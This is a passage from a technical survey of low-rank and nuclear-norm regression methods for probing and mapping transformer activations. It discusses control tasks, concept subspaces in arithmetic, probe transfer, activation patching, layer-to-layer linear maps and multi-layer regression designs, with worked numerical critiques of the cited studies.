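| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Limiting the probe's rank to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on part-of-speech tagging and by 7.2 points on the control task of predicting random tags. Most of the 44 possible directions were therefore unnecessary for parts of speech but useful for memorising words. The limit did not prevent memorisation, since the rank-10 probe still got 64% of the random tags right.

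Hewitt and Liang list the unrestricted linear probe as having rank 1,000, but they note that the number of outputs already limits the rank, so their rank-45 setting did not restrict the probe.

Control tasks can change how we interpret a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The first layer's higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identity. An untrained network applied to ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6.

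### Nuclear norm probes and simple word encodings

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argued that no single level of complexity is right for a probe. They proposed plotting the best accuracy at each level of complexity and comparing representations by the area under this curve. For linear probes, they measured complexity by rank or by nuclear norm. For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 100 linear probes with softmax loss, 50 with a nuclear norm penalty and 50 with a rank limit. The penalty strengths ranged from 2⁻¹⁰ to 8, and the researchers also fitted probes without a penalty.

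The study compared BERT, a transformer whose vectors depend on the whole sentence, with simpler encodings that give a word the same vector in every sentence. These included fastText, a set of pretrained word vectors, and a "one-hot" encoding that starts from random vectors. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, at least one of these two matched or beat BERT on part-of-speech labelling at every nuclear norm. The one-hot encoding was best for the simplest probes in all five languages.

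The result is weaker when complexity is measured by rank. These are the areas for part-of-speech labelling, where higher is better:

| Language | BERT, nuclear norm | fastText, nuclear norm | BERT, rank | fastText, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
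| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

FastText beats BERT in three languages under the nuclear norm but only in Turkish under rank. The one-hot encoding has a smaller area than BERT in every language under both measures.

This is partly because the task is easy. Assigning each word its most common tag in the training data gives 72% to 87% accuracy, depending on the language. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend harder tasks, such as recovering the full grammatical tree of a sentence. On that task, the English areas were 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, using nonlinear probes and a different measure of complexity.

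#### A comparison that depends on scale

The other part of the explanation may be that the nuclear norm depends on the scale of the activations, so a representation with large values appears to need a simpler probe. In English, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) scored lower than BERT under the nuclear norm (0.87 versus 0.91) but slightly higher under rank (0.81 versus 0.80). A difference in scale could cause this reversal, but the paper doesn't test that.

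The problem is worse for the one-hot encoding. Pimentel and colleagues kept the other representations fixed but trained the one-hot encoding's word vectors together with the probe, and they applied the penalty only to the probe. Training could therefore enlarge the word vectors and shrink the probe's weights without changing any prediction, so the encoding's success at low nuclear norms is weak evidence about language.

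Lee and Kondor prove that if two models compute identical scores from their final activations through a linear layer, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map relates the two sets of activations. Such a map preserves a probe's rank but not necessarily its nuclear norm, so a comparison between models should use rank or penalise XB instead of B.

Pimentel and colleagues also try to interpret the penalty as a prior distribution over probes. In their derivation, they mistakenly equate the squared nuclear norm with the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of squared entries. The two are equal only for matrices of rank 1 or 0. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 1, the squared nuclear norm is (3 + 1)² = 16, while the squared Frobenius norm is 3² + 1² = 10. The normal prior they derive corresponds to a ridge penalty, which does not favour low rank. The mistake does not affect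 their experiments, which penalised the nuclear norm itself.

### Testing directions against shuffled labels

In a newer study of arithmetic, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) chose the rank from the data. They recorded activations of GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B at the equals sign of problems such as "23 × 17 =". They kept only problems the model answered correctly and tested 108 concepts, including digits, carries and partial products, at five layers.

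Their method has four steps:

1. Average the activations of all problems with the same value of the concept, such as the same units digit.
2. Subtract the overall mean from each average and weight it by the square root of its share of the problems.
3. Stack the results as rows and compute the singular value decomposition.
4. Shuffle the labels 1,000 times, repeat the calculation, and keep the leading directions whose singular values exceed the 99th percentile of the corresponding shuffled values.

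This is reduced-rank regression with the class labels as predictors and the activations as the response. The least-squares fit gives each problem the average activation of its class, and steps 2 and 3 find the principal components of these fitted values. The method therefore finds directions along which the class averages differ, which are not always the best directions for predicting the class. For example, if the covariance matrix of the activations has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) and a response depends only on the first coordinate, the average activation shifts along (5, 4) as the response changes. Regressing the response on the activations would find (1, 0), which is 39° away.

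At least one direction passed the test in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. The median number of directions was nine, which is also the maximum for a digit with ten possible values, so the number may often reflect how many values a concept has rather than how the model represents it.

Rank also overstates the number of separate quantities when a concept lies on a curve. One number specifies a position on a circle, but the circle spans two dimensions. Kumar and colleagues compared several shapes and found that the best fit in 1,208 of 1,457 cases was a "ribbon", a helix that spans up to five dimensions and whose radius changes with the value.

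The shuffled baseline is stricter for concepts in low-variance directions. Suppose there are 10,000 problems, a concept with ten equally common values, and an irrelevant direction with variance 100. Chance differences between the class averages give the irrelevant direction a singular value of about √(100 × 9/10,000) = 0.3. A concept that completely determines a direction with variance 0.01 gives a singular value of at most 0.1. The irrelevant direction is tested first because its singular value is larger, and it usually fails, so a rule that stops at the first failure usually misses the concept.

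#### Whose direction is it?

Passing a permutation test shows that activations differ with the concept's value, but another concept may cause the difference. In 23 × 17, the units digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so any model that represents this partial product also separates the units digits.

Kumar and colleagues found that between 78% and 91% of concept pairs overlapped more than random subspaces did. Random subspaces are too lenient a baseline because they spread over all 4,096 dimensions, while differences between class averages concentrate in high-variance directions even when the labels are shuffled. Subspaces computed from shuffled labels would be a better baseline.

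They also removed the subspaces of related concepts from the activations and checked whether the evidence for a concept's shape increased. It did in only 19% of 1,330 cases. In the rest, they call the shape inherited from the related concepts. The shape was inherited in all 217 cases for answer digits and carries. This follows partly from the definition. The average activation for each units digit is a weighted average of the averages for the partial products, so removing the partial products' subspace also removes the digit's.

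### When an accurate probe needs large weights

A concept can require very large weights even if it depends on a single direction. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) studies models with one attention layer that count the spaces in a text of up to L characters. Softmax attention averages over tokens, so each extra space moves the average less than the one before. For a text of n spaces, the activation lies a fraction n/(n + γ) of the way along a line segment, where γ is the attention weight of an end marker relative to a space.

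A linear regression needs the steps to be nearly equal, so all the counts must lie near the start of the segment. For the rounded output to be the right count, γ must grow like L², and the read-out must magnify the small differences by a similar factor. The embedding and the read-out vector can share this magnification, so each needs a length proportional to L. If the model rescales the result of attention to a fixed length, the read-out alone must supply the magnification, and its length grows like L^(3/2). With an additional learned rescaling, the required length grows like L^(3/4).

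In trained 16-dimensional models with fixed-length activations, regression placed all 1,001 counts from 0 to 1,000 on an arc of 0.0002 radians. The activations have length √16 = 4, so the arc is only 0.0008 long, and a regression has to multiply position along it by about 1.25 million to recover the counts.

A nuclear norm penalty on B would remove this direction very early as τ increases. If the counts are evenly spread, their coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.00023. If we also standardise the response, and the other inputs are uncorrelated with this coordinate, the penalty removes it once τ reaches about 0.00023n, where n is the number of samples. For an equally predictable response that depends on a coordinate with standard deviation 1, the penalty doesn't remove the coordinate until τ = n. A rank limit treats the two directions equally because both explain the same variance.

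In theory, classification avoids the large weights. Let tₙ be the position of count n along the segment. If class c has weight 2t_c along the segment and offset −t_c², its score is tₙ² − (tₙ − t_c)², which is highest for the class closest to tₙ. All the weight vectors are multiples of one vector, so a rank-1 probe can separate 1,001 classes. In the trained classifiers, the counts were spread over 1.7 radians and every weight vector was shorter than 7.

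The smallest gap between the best and second-best scores fell from about 10⁻³ at L = 100 to 10⁻⁶ at L = 1,000. Training succeeded only with an extra multiplier applied to all the scores, and the reported weights exclude this multiplier. In a logistic probe it is part of B, so a norm penalty would shrink it too.

These models learned their activations together with the read-out, so the experiment doesn't show that activations for different counts lie this close together in large language models. However, Shaffy and colleagues report that activations for neighbouring high counts in Qwen3-4B lie closer together than those for low counts. If a penalised probe fails to find a concept, it is sensible to refit with a rank limit and a much weaker penalty before concluding that the concept is absent.

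### Directions that no probe reads

The scores from a collection of linear probes depend only on the part of an activation that lies in the input subspace of the stacked matrix B. Lee and Kondor prove that if probes on two models give the same scores on every input, an invertible linear map relates the parts of the activations that the probes use. The rest of the two activation spaces need not correspond.

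They used this to move probes between models without new labels. They trained 11 probes for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment on Qwen2.5-7B, ran the same unlabelled texts through both Qwen and another model, and fitted a ridge regression between the two sets of input-subspace coordinates. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. On Mistral-7B, AUROC ranged from 0.67 for jailbreaking to 0.97 for sentiment. With a randomly initialised model, AUROC was close to chance for four of the five concepts tested.

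Nearly identical probes do not help, because they add almost nothing to the input subspace and make its smallest singular value very small. Converting coordinates divides by that value, which amplifies errors.

A low-rank fit can miss concepts that lie outside the input subspace. In a test with eight probes, only 1.4% of the direction of a separate probe for privacy violations lay in the subspace. Transfer through the subspace reached an AUROC of 0.68 on both Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral, while a map between the full activations reached 0.95 and 0.93. Lee and Kondor regard the drop as a useful warning that the original probes did not cover the concept. It also means the low-rank map discarded information that the full map could use.

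Linear probes of any rank cannot detect information that exists only in a product of activation coordinates. In a synthetic test, the label was whether two hidden yes/no variables were equal. Linear probes stayed at 50% accuracy, while probes that included products of coordinates reached 100%.

### Does the model use these directions?

To test whether a model uses a probe subspace, Kumar and colleagues ablated it, replacing the part of each activation inside the subspace with its average over all problems. This lowered arithmetic accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Ablating only the directions that the fitted shape occupies, of which there are at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points.

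Any intervention does some damage, so they compared ablating the shape's directions with ablating random subspaces of the same rank. For the 12 most basic concepts, ablating the shape's directions changed the correct answer's score by at least 0.5 more than a random ablation did in 46% of cases. Detectable concepts therefore often had little measurable importance to the answer. Inherited shapes passed the 0.5 threshold about as often as the others (42% and 41% of all cases), so the model doesn't necessarily use a shape even when it belongs to the concept.

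At layer 4, ablation changed accuracy by less than two points on average. This weak effect does not prove that the model does not use the information, because the intervention changed only the equals sign, and later layers can still copy the same information from the tokens of the two numbers.

#### Patching a subspace for in-context learning

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested a subspace for the task that a model infers from examples in its prompt. For each of 34 relations, such as country and capital, they gave Llama-3-8B 90 prompts, each with 12 examples of the relation followed by a new query. They also made a corrupted version of each prompt by shuffling the answers in the examples so that the relation was no longer clear.

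Tang and colleagues filled X with layer 30 activations at the last token and Y with the unembedding vector of the correct answer, which the model uses to score that token as its output. They took the singular value decomposition of XᵀY/n and kept the fewest left singular vectors that accounted for 98% of the sum of squared singular values, which was 68 to 73 of the 4,096 directions.

They then ran the model on a corrupted prompt and replaced the part of its activation inside the subspace with the corresponding part from the clean prompt, a technique called patching. Accuracy was 66.0% with clean prompts and 40.0% with corrupted ones. Patching a 73-dimensional subspace raised it to 60.5%, which recovers 20.5 of the 26 lost points, or 78.8%. They repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and on a task in which Llama had to infer whether to translate into French or Spanish:

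| Share of lost accuracy recovered | Llama, facts | Qwen, facts | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation patched | 98.1% | 100% | 72.0% |
| Subspace only | 78.8% | 83.7% | 40.5% |
| All other directions | 0% | −47% | 1.0% |
| Directions in the subspace | 73 | 45 | 92 |

In another test, they patched in an activation from a different relation and counted how often the model gave the answer for that relation. Patching within the subspace produced that answer in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same rank, 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task, and 2.5% without patching.

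A random subspace contains little of the difference between two activations, so patching it also changes the activation much less. A separate experiment avoided this problem by adding noise of equal size either inside or outside the subspace. With noise about twice as long as the activation, accuracy on questions the model had originally answered correctly fell to just over 20% when the noise was inside the subspace and to about two thirds when it was outside.

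The directions outside the subspace were sometimes useful. When Tang and colleagues added the effect of the examples to a prompt that had none, these directions gave 58% accuracy with 12 examples, up from 39% with one. The subspace gave about 66%, and the full model 75%.

#### The task or the answer?

The subspace may encode the answer as well as the relation. Layer 30 is close to the end of Llama's 32 layers, the clean and corrupted prompts contain the same query, and Y consists of vectors for the correct answers. The clean activation may already encode "Paris", and if so, patching could insert that answer. The test with different relations has the same weakness, because it uses the same entity for both.

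A patch from a different query could distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the clean prompt asks for the capital of France and the corrupted one for the capital of Japan. Patching should produce "Tokyo" if the subspace carries the relation and "Paris" if it carries the answer. Another possible check is to remove the answer's unembedding vector before the analysis. When Kumar and colleagues did this for arithmetic, the shape's directions still had 61% of the probe subspace's effect on accuracy, compared with 64% before.

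#### How the estimator differs from reduced-rank regression

Tang and colleagues say their subspace is equivalent to the leading directions of a linear probe's weight matrix. In general this holds only if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances, because least squares multiplies XᵀY by (XᵀX)⁻¹. Their theorem on recovering the true subspace includes the inverse covariance matrix, but they leave it out of their experiment. They therefore find the directions in which activations change together with the answer, rather than those a regression would use to predict it, as in the example with directions (5, 4) and (1, 0).

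The 98% rule also differs from a noise threshold because it selects some directions even if X and Y are unrelated. With more data, the number of directions selected fell from 69 to about 61, which suggests that some of the original 69 were noise.

But leaving out the inverse can make patching safer. Suppose the first activation coordinate is 1 or −1 depending on the concept, and the second is unrelated to the concept and has a standard deviation of only 0.001. With 50,000 tokens and unit noise in the response, the standard error of the second least-squares weight is about 4.5, so a regression could easily return the direction (1, 4.5). Patching along this direction to change the concept from −1 to 1 moves the first coordinate by only 0.09 and the second by 0.42, which is over 400 times its standard deviation. If later layers respond to this value, the output changes even though the model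 doesn't normally use that coordinate.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with random subspaces of equal rank does not rule out this kind of false positive. The second coordinate has almost no covariance with the response, so the method of Tang and colleagues would barely include it. A researcher who wants to patch a reduced-rank fit should therefore add a ridge penalty and check that the patched activations stay within their normal range in every direction.

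## Maps between layers and joint fits over many layers

The probes in the previous section predict labels from one layer at a time. The same estimators can also predict one layer's activations from another's, or combine all of a model's layers in a single regression. Predicting one layer from another needs some care because each layer adds its output to its input.

### Why the identity gets in the way

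Let X hold the activations at one layer and X′ those at the next. Then X′ = X + D, where the update D is everything the layer adds to the residual stream. The best linear map from X to X′ is I + M, where I is the identity matrix and M is the best linear map from X to D. M may have low rank, but I has rank p, so the sum usually has full or nearly full rank.

Suppose the activations have four dimensions, X has orthonormal columns, and the layer triples the first coordinate and leaves the other three unchanged. The whole map is diagonal with entries 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the update is diagonal with entries 2, 0, 0 and 0. A nuclear norm penalty with τ = 1 on the whole map lowers every singular value by 1. The fitted map then has diagonal entries 2, 0, 0 and 0, so it predicts zero for the three coordinates that the layer copied. Its squared prediction error is 1 + 3 = 4.

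The remedy is to regress the update on the earlier layer, by minimising

½‖(X′ − X) − XM‖² + τ‖M‖∗

With the same τ, the update's entries become 1, 0, 0 and 0. Adding the identity back gives a map with entries 2, 1, 1 and 1, whose squared error is only 1. Fitting the update also reduces the error under a rank limit, since a rank-1 fit of the whole map has an error of 3, while a rank-1 fit of the update has none.

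At a realistic size of 4,096 dimensions, the identity has a nuclear norm of 4,096, far larger than the 50 of an update with five singular values of 10. Ordinary least squares avoids this problem because regressing X′ on X gives exactly I plus the regression of D on X. Ridge regression does not avoid it, because it shrinks the whole map towards zero when it should shrink it towards the identity.

Over many layers, a plain copy of the earlier activation may be the wrong baseline. If the later activation is 1.5 times the earlier one plus a rank-1 update, subtracting the earlier activation leaves half of that activation, at full rank, plus the update. It is therefore worth fitting a single multiplier c first and then penalising B − cI.

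### How linear are the updates?

The identity also inflates measures of fit. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, computed the share of variance in each layer that a linear map from the previous layer explains. The score was close to 0.99 in GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models. It dropped markedly when they predicted each layer's update instead of its full output, and they attribute the high scores partly to the updates being small.

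Because the two regressions leave the same residuals, their scores are tied together:

1 − R²(whole) = (1 − R²(update)) × ‖D‖²/‖X′‖²

A score of 0.99 means that a linear map explains half of the update if the update accounts for 2% of the later layer's sum of squares, and none of it if the update accounts for 1%. Massive activations can raise the score further, since they pass through many layers almost unchanged.

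Adjacent layers can have similar activations even when the updates between them are nonlinear. When Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with an extra loss term that made adjacent layers' activations more similar, the updates became less linear. They suggest that the models compensated with stronger nonlinear processing.

*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) avoids the identity by predicting only the feed-forward block's output from its input. It finds that the quality of the linear fit depends on what a block has learned, not on the architecture. Where the fit is good, one linear layer with an eighth of the parameters can replace the block with almost no loss. To find out what the linear part misses, the paper freezes it and adds a rank-16 term built from products of activation coordinates.

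Work on making models faster uses the same regressions. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) uses canonical correlations between a layer's inputs and outputs to bound the error of replacing the layer with a linear map. If the outputs include the copied stream, these correlations carry little information about the update. An update that is pure noise with 1% of the stream's variance in every direction still gives correlations of 0.995. *ReplaceMe* (2025) replaces several consecutive blocks with one linear map, estimated from activations before and after those blocks, and merges it into an existing weight matrix.

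### Linear shortcuts and low-rank lenses

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of maps between distant layers in *Jump to Conclusions*. For every pair of layers in GPT-2 (48 layers, 1,600 dimensions) and in BERT (24 layers, 1,024 dimensions), they fitted a map by least squares, with no limit on its rank. They trained the maps on one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, tested them on 3,000 more sentences, and compared them with copying the earlier activation unchanged.

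The fitted maps explained more variance than copying did throughout both networks. Copying failed between most layers of BERT, possibly because BERT rescales the residual stream after every addition. Yom Din and colleagues then converted the predicted final activations into next-token predictions. The top prediction from GPT-2's early layers matched the full model's in 28% to 45% of cases, and the fitted map usually beat copying by more than 20 percentage points up to layer 44. When they replaced individual parts of the network with linear maps, replacing attention reduced precision the least.

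These fits used 9,000 tokens for 1,600 dimensions, or only 5.6 tokens per dimension. If the residuals behaved like independent noise, estimation error would add about 22% of the residual variance to the prediction error on new tokens. Limiting the update to rank 100 would reduce this to roughly 2%, but would lose whatever the discarded directions contribute.

A lens is a map of this kind that turns an intermediate activation into a next-token prediction. The "tuned lens" learns a full p by p matrix for each layer. Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026), in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability*, replaced it with a low-rank one. For an activation h, their lens computes

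softmax(W(h + ABh))

where W is the model's own unembedding matrix, and A and B here are narrow matrices whose product has rank r. The lens passes h through unchanged and limits the rank only of the correction, which is the fix described above. They trained it for 500 steps to match the model's final output probabilities.

They tried ranks of 1/4, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 of the model's width. For each rank, they measured how far the lens's prediction diverged from the model's final output, and how much larger this divergence was than the tuned lens's. As the rank fell from 1/4 to 1/64 of the width, the average gap between the two lenses grew from about 0.13 to 0.39 on Qwen 7B, from 0.05 to 0.21 on OLMo 7B, and from 0.09 to 0.25 on Gemma 9B. They chose 1/32, which needs a sixteenth of the tuned lens's parameters. Across model sizes up to 32 billion parameters, the average gap at that rank was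 0.12 for OLMo, 0.15 for Qwen and 0.14 for Gemma.

A gap of 0.15 is noticeable because the divergences themselves were at most about 1.4 in the largest models, although Trimigno and colleagues call the loss in fidelity negligible. The gap is an average of absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether the low-rank lens was worse or better at a given layer. The lens was still useful in practice, since on instruction-tuned models it was not trained on, it let about half of all tokens skip the remaining layers, with over 90% agreement with the full model.

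Their spectral evidence for low rank is harder to accept. In OLMo's tuned lenses, an entropy-based measure of rank was below 3% of the width, while the participation ratio was about half the width. Under the usual definitions, the participation ratio cannot exceed the entropy-based measure, so at least one of them must follow a different definition. The experiment that limited the rank directly is better evidence, but it concerns only the directions that affect the next token. A map that had to reproduce the whole final activation might need a much higher rank.

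### Truncating maps built from attention heads

The product of an attention head's reading and writing matrices is a p by p matrix of low rank. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) summed these products over 80 heads in Llama-2-7B that copy word meanings and, separately, over 80 heads that copy literal tokens. Neither sum includes the identity matrix, because heads only write updates.

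They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, counting an answer as correct if Beijing was the nearest word. Applying the matrix for meanings raised accuracy from 47% on raw activations to 80%. The matrix for literal tokens worked better for changes of spelling, such as code to coding.

Both matrices have full rank, which is unsurprising because the ranks of 80 rank-128 matrices add up to 10,240, more than twice the 4,096 dimensions available. But keeping only the 256 largest singular values did not damage accuracy, so the task did not need all the directions.

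The test is lenient, though. Finding the nearest word among a limited set depends only on distances, and projecting onto 256 random directions changes a typical distance by only about 4%, after correcting for an overall change in scale. Feucht and colleagues did not report a comparison between the truncated matrices and such random projections, which would show whether the leading 256 directions work better than random ones.

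### Four designs for many layers

A model with 32 layers of 4,096 dimensions produces 131,072 numbers per token. Let Xₖ be the activations at layer k, Dₖ the update that layer k adds, and Y the scores for 100 concepts. There are four main ways to use all the layers. The last column gives the memory for the second-moment matrices in single precision:

| Design | Objective to minimise | Common basis | Memory |
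|---|---|---|---|
| Layers as predictors | ‖Y − Σₖ XₖBₖ‖², with a rank limit on the stacked B or a penalty on each Bₖ | Not needed | 69 GB |
| Layers as responses | ‖[D₁ … D₃₂] − XB‖², with a rank limit on B | Not needed | 2.2 GB |
| One shared factor | Σₖ ‖Y − XₖUVₖᵀ‖², with r columns in U | Needed | 2.2 GB |
| Separate fits | ‖Y − XₖBₖ‖² for each layer, with a rank limit on each Bₖ | Needed to compare angles | 0.07 GB per layer |

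A common basis means that the same direction carries the same information at every layer. The residual stream makes this plausible, because what layer 5 writes along a direction is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between changes it. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that weight matrices in adjacent layers tend to align on the side that connects to the residual stream, including in Llama-3.1-8B. But a model can move a concept to a new direction. A simple check is to apply a probe trained on one layer's activations to another layer's without refitting it.

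#### Layers as predictors

The first design suits the question of which layers contribute to a prediction. Li, Liu and Chen (2018), in *Integrative Multi-View Reduced-Rank Regression*, developed it for data where predictors come in groups, such as medical history and living conditions. They give each group its own nuclear norm penalty:

(1/2n)‖Y − Σₖ XₖBₖ‖² + λ Σₖ wₖ‖Bₖ‖∗

The weight wₖ is d₁(Xₖ)(√q + √rank(Xₖ))/n, where d₁ is the largest singular value. If one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's, its coefficients shrink by a factor of ten and its weight grows by the same factor, so the difference in scale has no effect. However, a massive activation raises d₁, which increases the penalty on every other direction in that layer.

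The fit can set a whole Bₖ to zero and give the remaining layers different ranks. If three layers each contribute five directions and affect separate combinations of the responses, the layer-by-layer model has 62,865 free parameters. A single rank limit on the stacked B would have to be 15, which allows almost 2 million. But if all 32 layers affect the same five combinations, a single limit of 5 allows 655,835 parameters, and the layer-by-layer model has 670,560.

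Li and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 500 samples, 100 responses and blocks of 50 predictors. The table shows prediction errors:

| Setting | Penalty per block | Adaptive penalty on XB | Rank limit plus ridge | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, different response directions | 7.22 | 7.76 | 8.38 | 25.15 |
| The same, with predictors correlated at 0.9 | 4.21 | 4.69 | 4.52 | 25.15 |
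| Two blocks, the same 20 response directions | 10.13 | 7.81 | 8.25 | 25.16 |
| Five blocks, different response directions | 14.84 | 24.90 | 21.43 | 101.87 |

They regard heavily overlapping blocks as rare in practice, but overlap is probably normal for layers of one network, since each layer passes on most of what it received. A single rank limit therefore seems the better starting point for predicting labels, and the penalty per layer is more useful for selecting layers.

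Collinearity makes that selection unreliable, however. Suppose two adjacent layers have nearly identical activations and equal weights. Putting a coefficient matrix b entirely on the first layer gives a penalty of ‖b‖∗, and putting b/2 on each gives the same total, ½‖b‖∗ + ½‖b‖∗. Noise and small differences between the layers therefore determine which of them the fit selects. A single nuclear norm on the stacked matrix is smaller for the even split, at ‖b‖∗/√2, so penalizing it spreads the coefficients over both layers.

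Their prediction bound holds for any X, however collinear the layers, but it has the slower 1/√n form. Their coefficient bound requires restricted strong convexity with a constant c, and contains 1/c². If an error adds a direction to one layer's coefficients and subtracts it from the next layer's, it changes the predictions only through the update between the two layers. If the update's variance along that direction is 0.01 and the true B uses both layers, c is at most 0.0025. For uncorrelated layers with unit variance, c would be 0.5, so the coefficient bound is at least 40,000 times as large for the collinear layers.

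The joint fit also requires heavy computation. Its second-moment matrix takes 69 gigabytes in single precision and twice that in double, and factoring it takes about 33,000 times as many operations as factoring the matrix for one layer. With 50,000 tokens, there are fewer samples than predictors. Keeping 256 principal components per layer would shrink the matrix to 0.27 gigabytes, but it would discard low-variance directions without checking whether they predict Y.

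The case where only some layers share structure falls between using one penalty for all layers and using a separate penalty for each. *Hierarchical nuclear norm penalization for multi-view data* (Yi, Wong and Gaynanova, 2022) handles this case with a hierarchical penalty that keeps the problem convex. The method decomposes several data matrices on the same samples without predicting a response, so it could be used to look for signals shared only by the middle layers, for example.

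#### Layers as responses

The second design takes one set of inputs, such as the token embeddings, and predicts what each of the 32 layers adds. If B has low rank, the linear part of every layer's update depends on the same few input directions. Each layer has its own block of columns in B, so the layers can write in different directions.

Using updates as the responses solves the identity problem for all layers at once. Full activations accumulate every earlier update, so if they were the responses, the embeddings and the first layer's update would appear in all 32 blocks, and the last layer's update in only one. The fit would then mostly describe the early layers. Updates tend to differ in size between layers, so each block still needs rescaling.

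In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) used this additive structure to train models across slow internet connections. They confined the matrices that write to the stream to one small subspace, kept a fixed, high-rank part of the embeddings separate, and sent only the low-dimensional remainder between machines. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way converged as well as one trained without the constraint. This shows that a transformer can work with updates that share a small subspace, but not that ordinary training produces such a subspace.

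This design is a single reduced-rank regression with 131,072 responses, but fitting it takes less computation than that number suggests. With S = XᵀX/n and N = XᵀY/n, where Y now holds the updates, the input directions come from the eigenvectors of the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix S^(−1/2)NNᵀS^(−1/2). The rank penalty's prediction guarantee also extends to this regression. For five directions and 50,000 tokens, its noise term is about 0.0001 per entry in units of the noise variance, compared with 0.082 for least squares. But the guarantee assumes independent errors, and the residuals of a network's own updates are not independent noise.

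#### One factor shared by all layers

In the third design, every layer's fit uses the same r directions U but combines them with its own weights. For 32 layers, 100 concepts and rank 5, this requires 36,455 free parameters, compared with 670,560 for separate rank-5 fits. If all layers had the same activation covariance, we could place their least-squares coefficients side by side and find the exact solution with one reduced-rank calculation. When the covariances differ, no such formula exists, and the problem is not convex.

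Whitening each layer first does not help, because it can remove a factor that the layers share. Suppose all layers use the direction (1, 1), one layer has variances 1 and 1, and another has variances 1 and 9. After whitening, the first layer's direction is still (1, 1), but the second's is (1, 3), which is 27° away.

Zhang, Toso and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Linear Representation Learning from Non-IID Non-Isotropic Data*, show how to fit a representation U shared across tasks. The usual algorithm alternates between fitting each task's own weights by least squares and taking a gradient step on U, averaged over tasks. They found that using the same data for both steps biases the result, as do unequal variances in the inputs, and that adding tasks removes neither bias. Their version uses separate batches for the two steps and multiplies each task's gradient by the inverse of that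 task's input covariance matrix. In a simulation with 25 tasks, 50 inputs, 50 outputs, rank 7 and only mildly unequal variances, the usual algorithm stalled far from the true subspace, while theirs came close to it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the distance to the true subspace by a constant factor, up to an error that falls with the total data from all tasks. The guarantee suits activations in that it allows a different covariance for each task and dependence between samples within a task. It also has conditions that do not suit them. Each task needs at least p samples per round, tasks must be independent, and the starting subspace must already be close to the true one. The permitted starting distance, measured as the sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces, is at most 0.01 divided by the largest condition number. For a condition number of a million, it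 would have to be below one hundred-millionth. Zhang and colleagues note that their experiments often worked without a careful start.

#### Separate fits and their common subspace

Fitting each layer separately is the easiest design, and the fits can still be combined afterwards. The method is to stack the estimated coefficient vectors and take their leading singular directions. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, work out how accurate this can be. For m independent fits with n samples each and noise level σ, the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and true subspaces is at most a constant times

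σ√(p/(λnm)) + σ²√(p/(λ²n²m))

Here λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the average of bbᵀ over the fits, where b is a fit's true coefficient vector. It measures how strongly the fits use the weakest shared direction. The paper proves that no method can have a better worst-case rate under its conditions.

With one concept, unit noise, 50,000 tokens, and 32 layers whose coefficient vectors have length 1, the formula gives 0.05, or about 3°, if all the layers use the same direction (λ = 1). If one layer uses a second, perpendicular direction, λ is 1/32 and the formula gives 0.29, or about 17°. That is roughly the accuracy of a fit to that layer alone, as expected, since no other layer contains information about its direction. Earlier bounds had an extra factor that grows with the imbalance between directions. In this example they exceed 1, which makes them uninformative.

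The combination step needs a correction because least-squares errors are larger in low-variance directions. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0) in every fit, the activations have the covariance matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and σ²/n is 0.9. The errors have a covariance matrix with rows (0.5, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.5). Even with infinitely many fits, the average of b̂b̂ᵀ has rows (1.5, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.5), and its leading eigenvector is 19° away from the true direction.

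Cai and colleagues average the inverse covariance matrices of all the fits and use the result to rescale the coefficient vectors so that their errors are equally large in every direction. They then find the leading directions and undo the rescaling. When all fits share the same X, this is exactly reduced-rank regression, so the correction extends the three-step procedure to fits with different activations.

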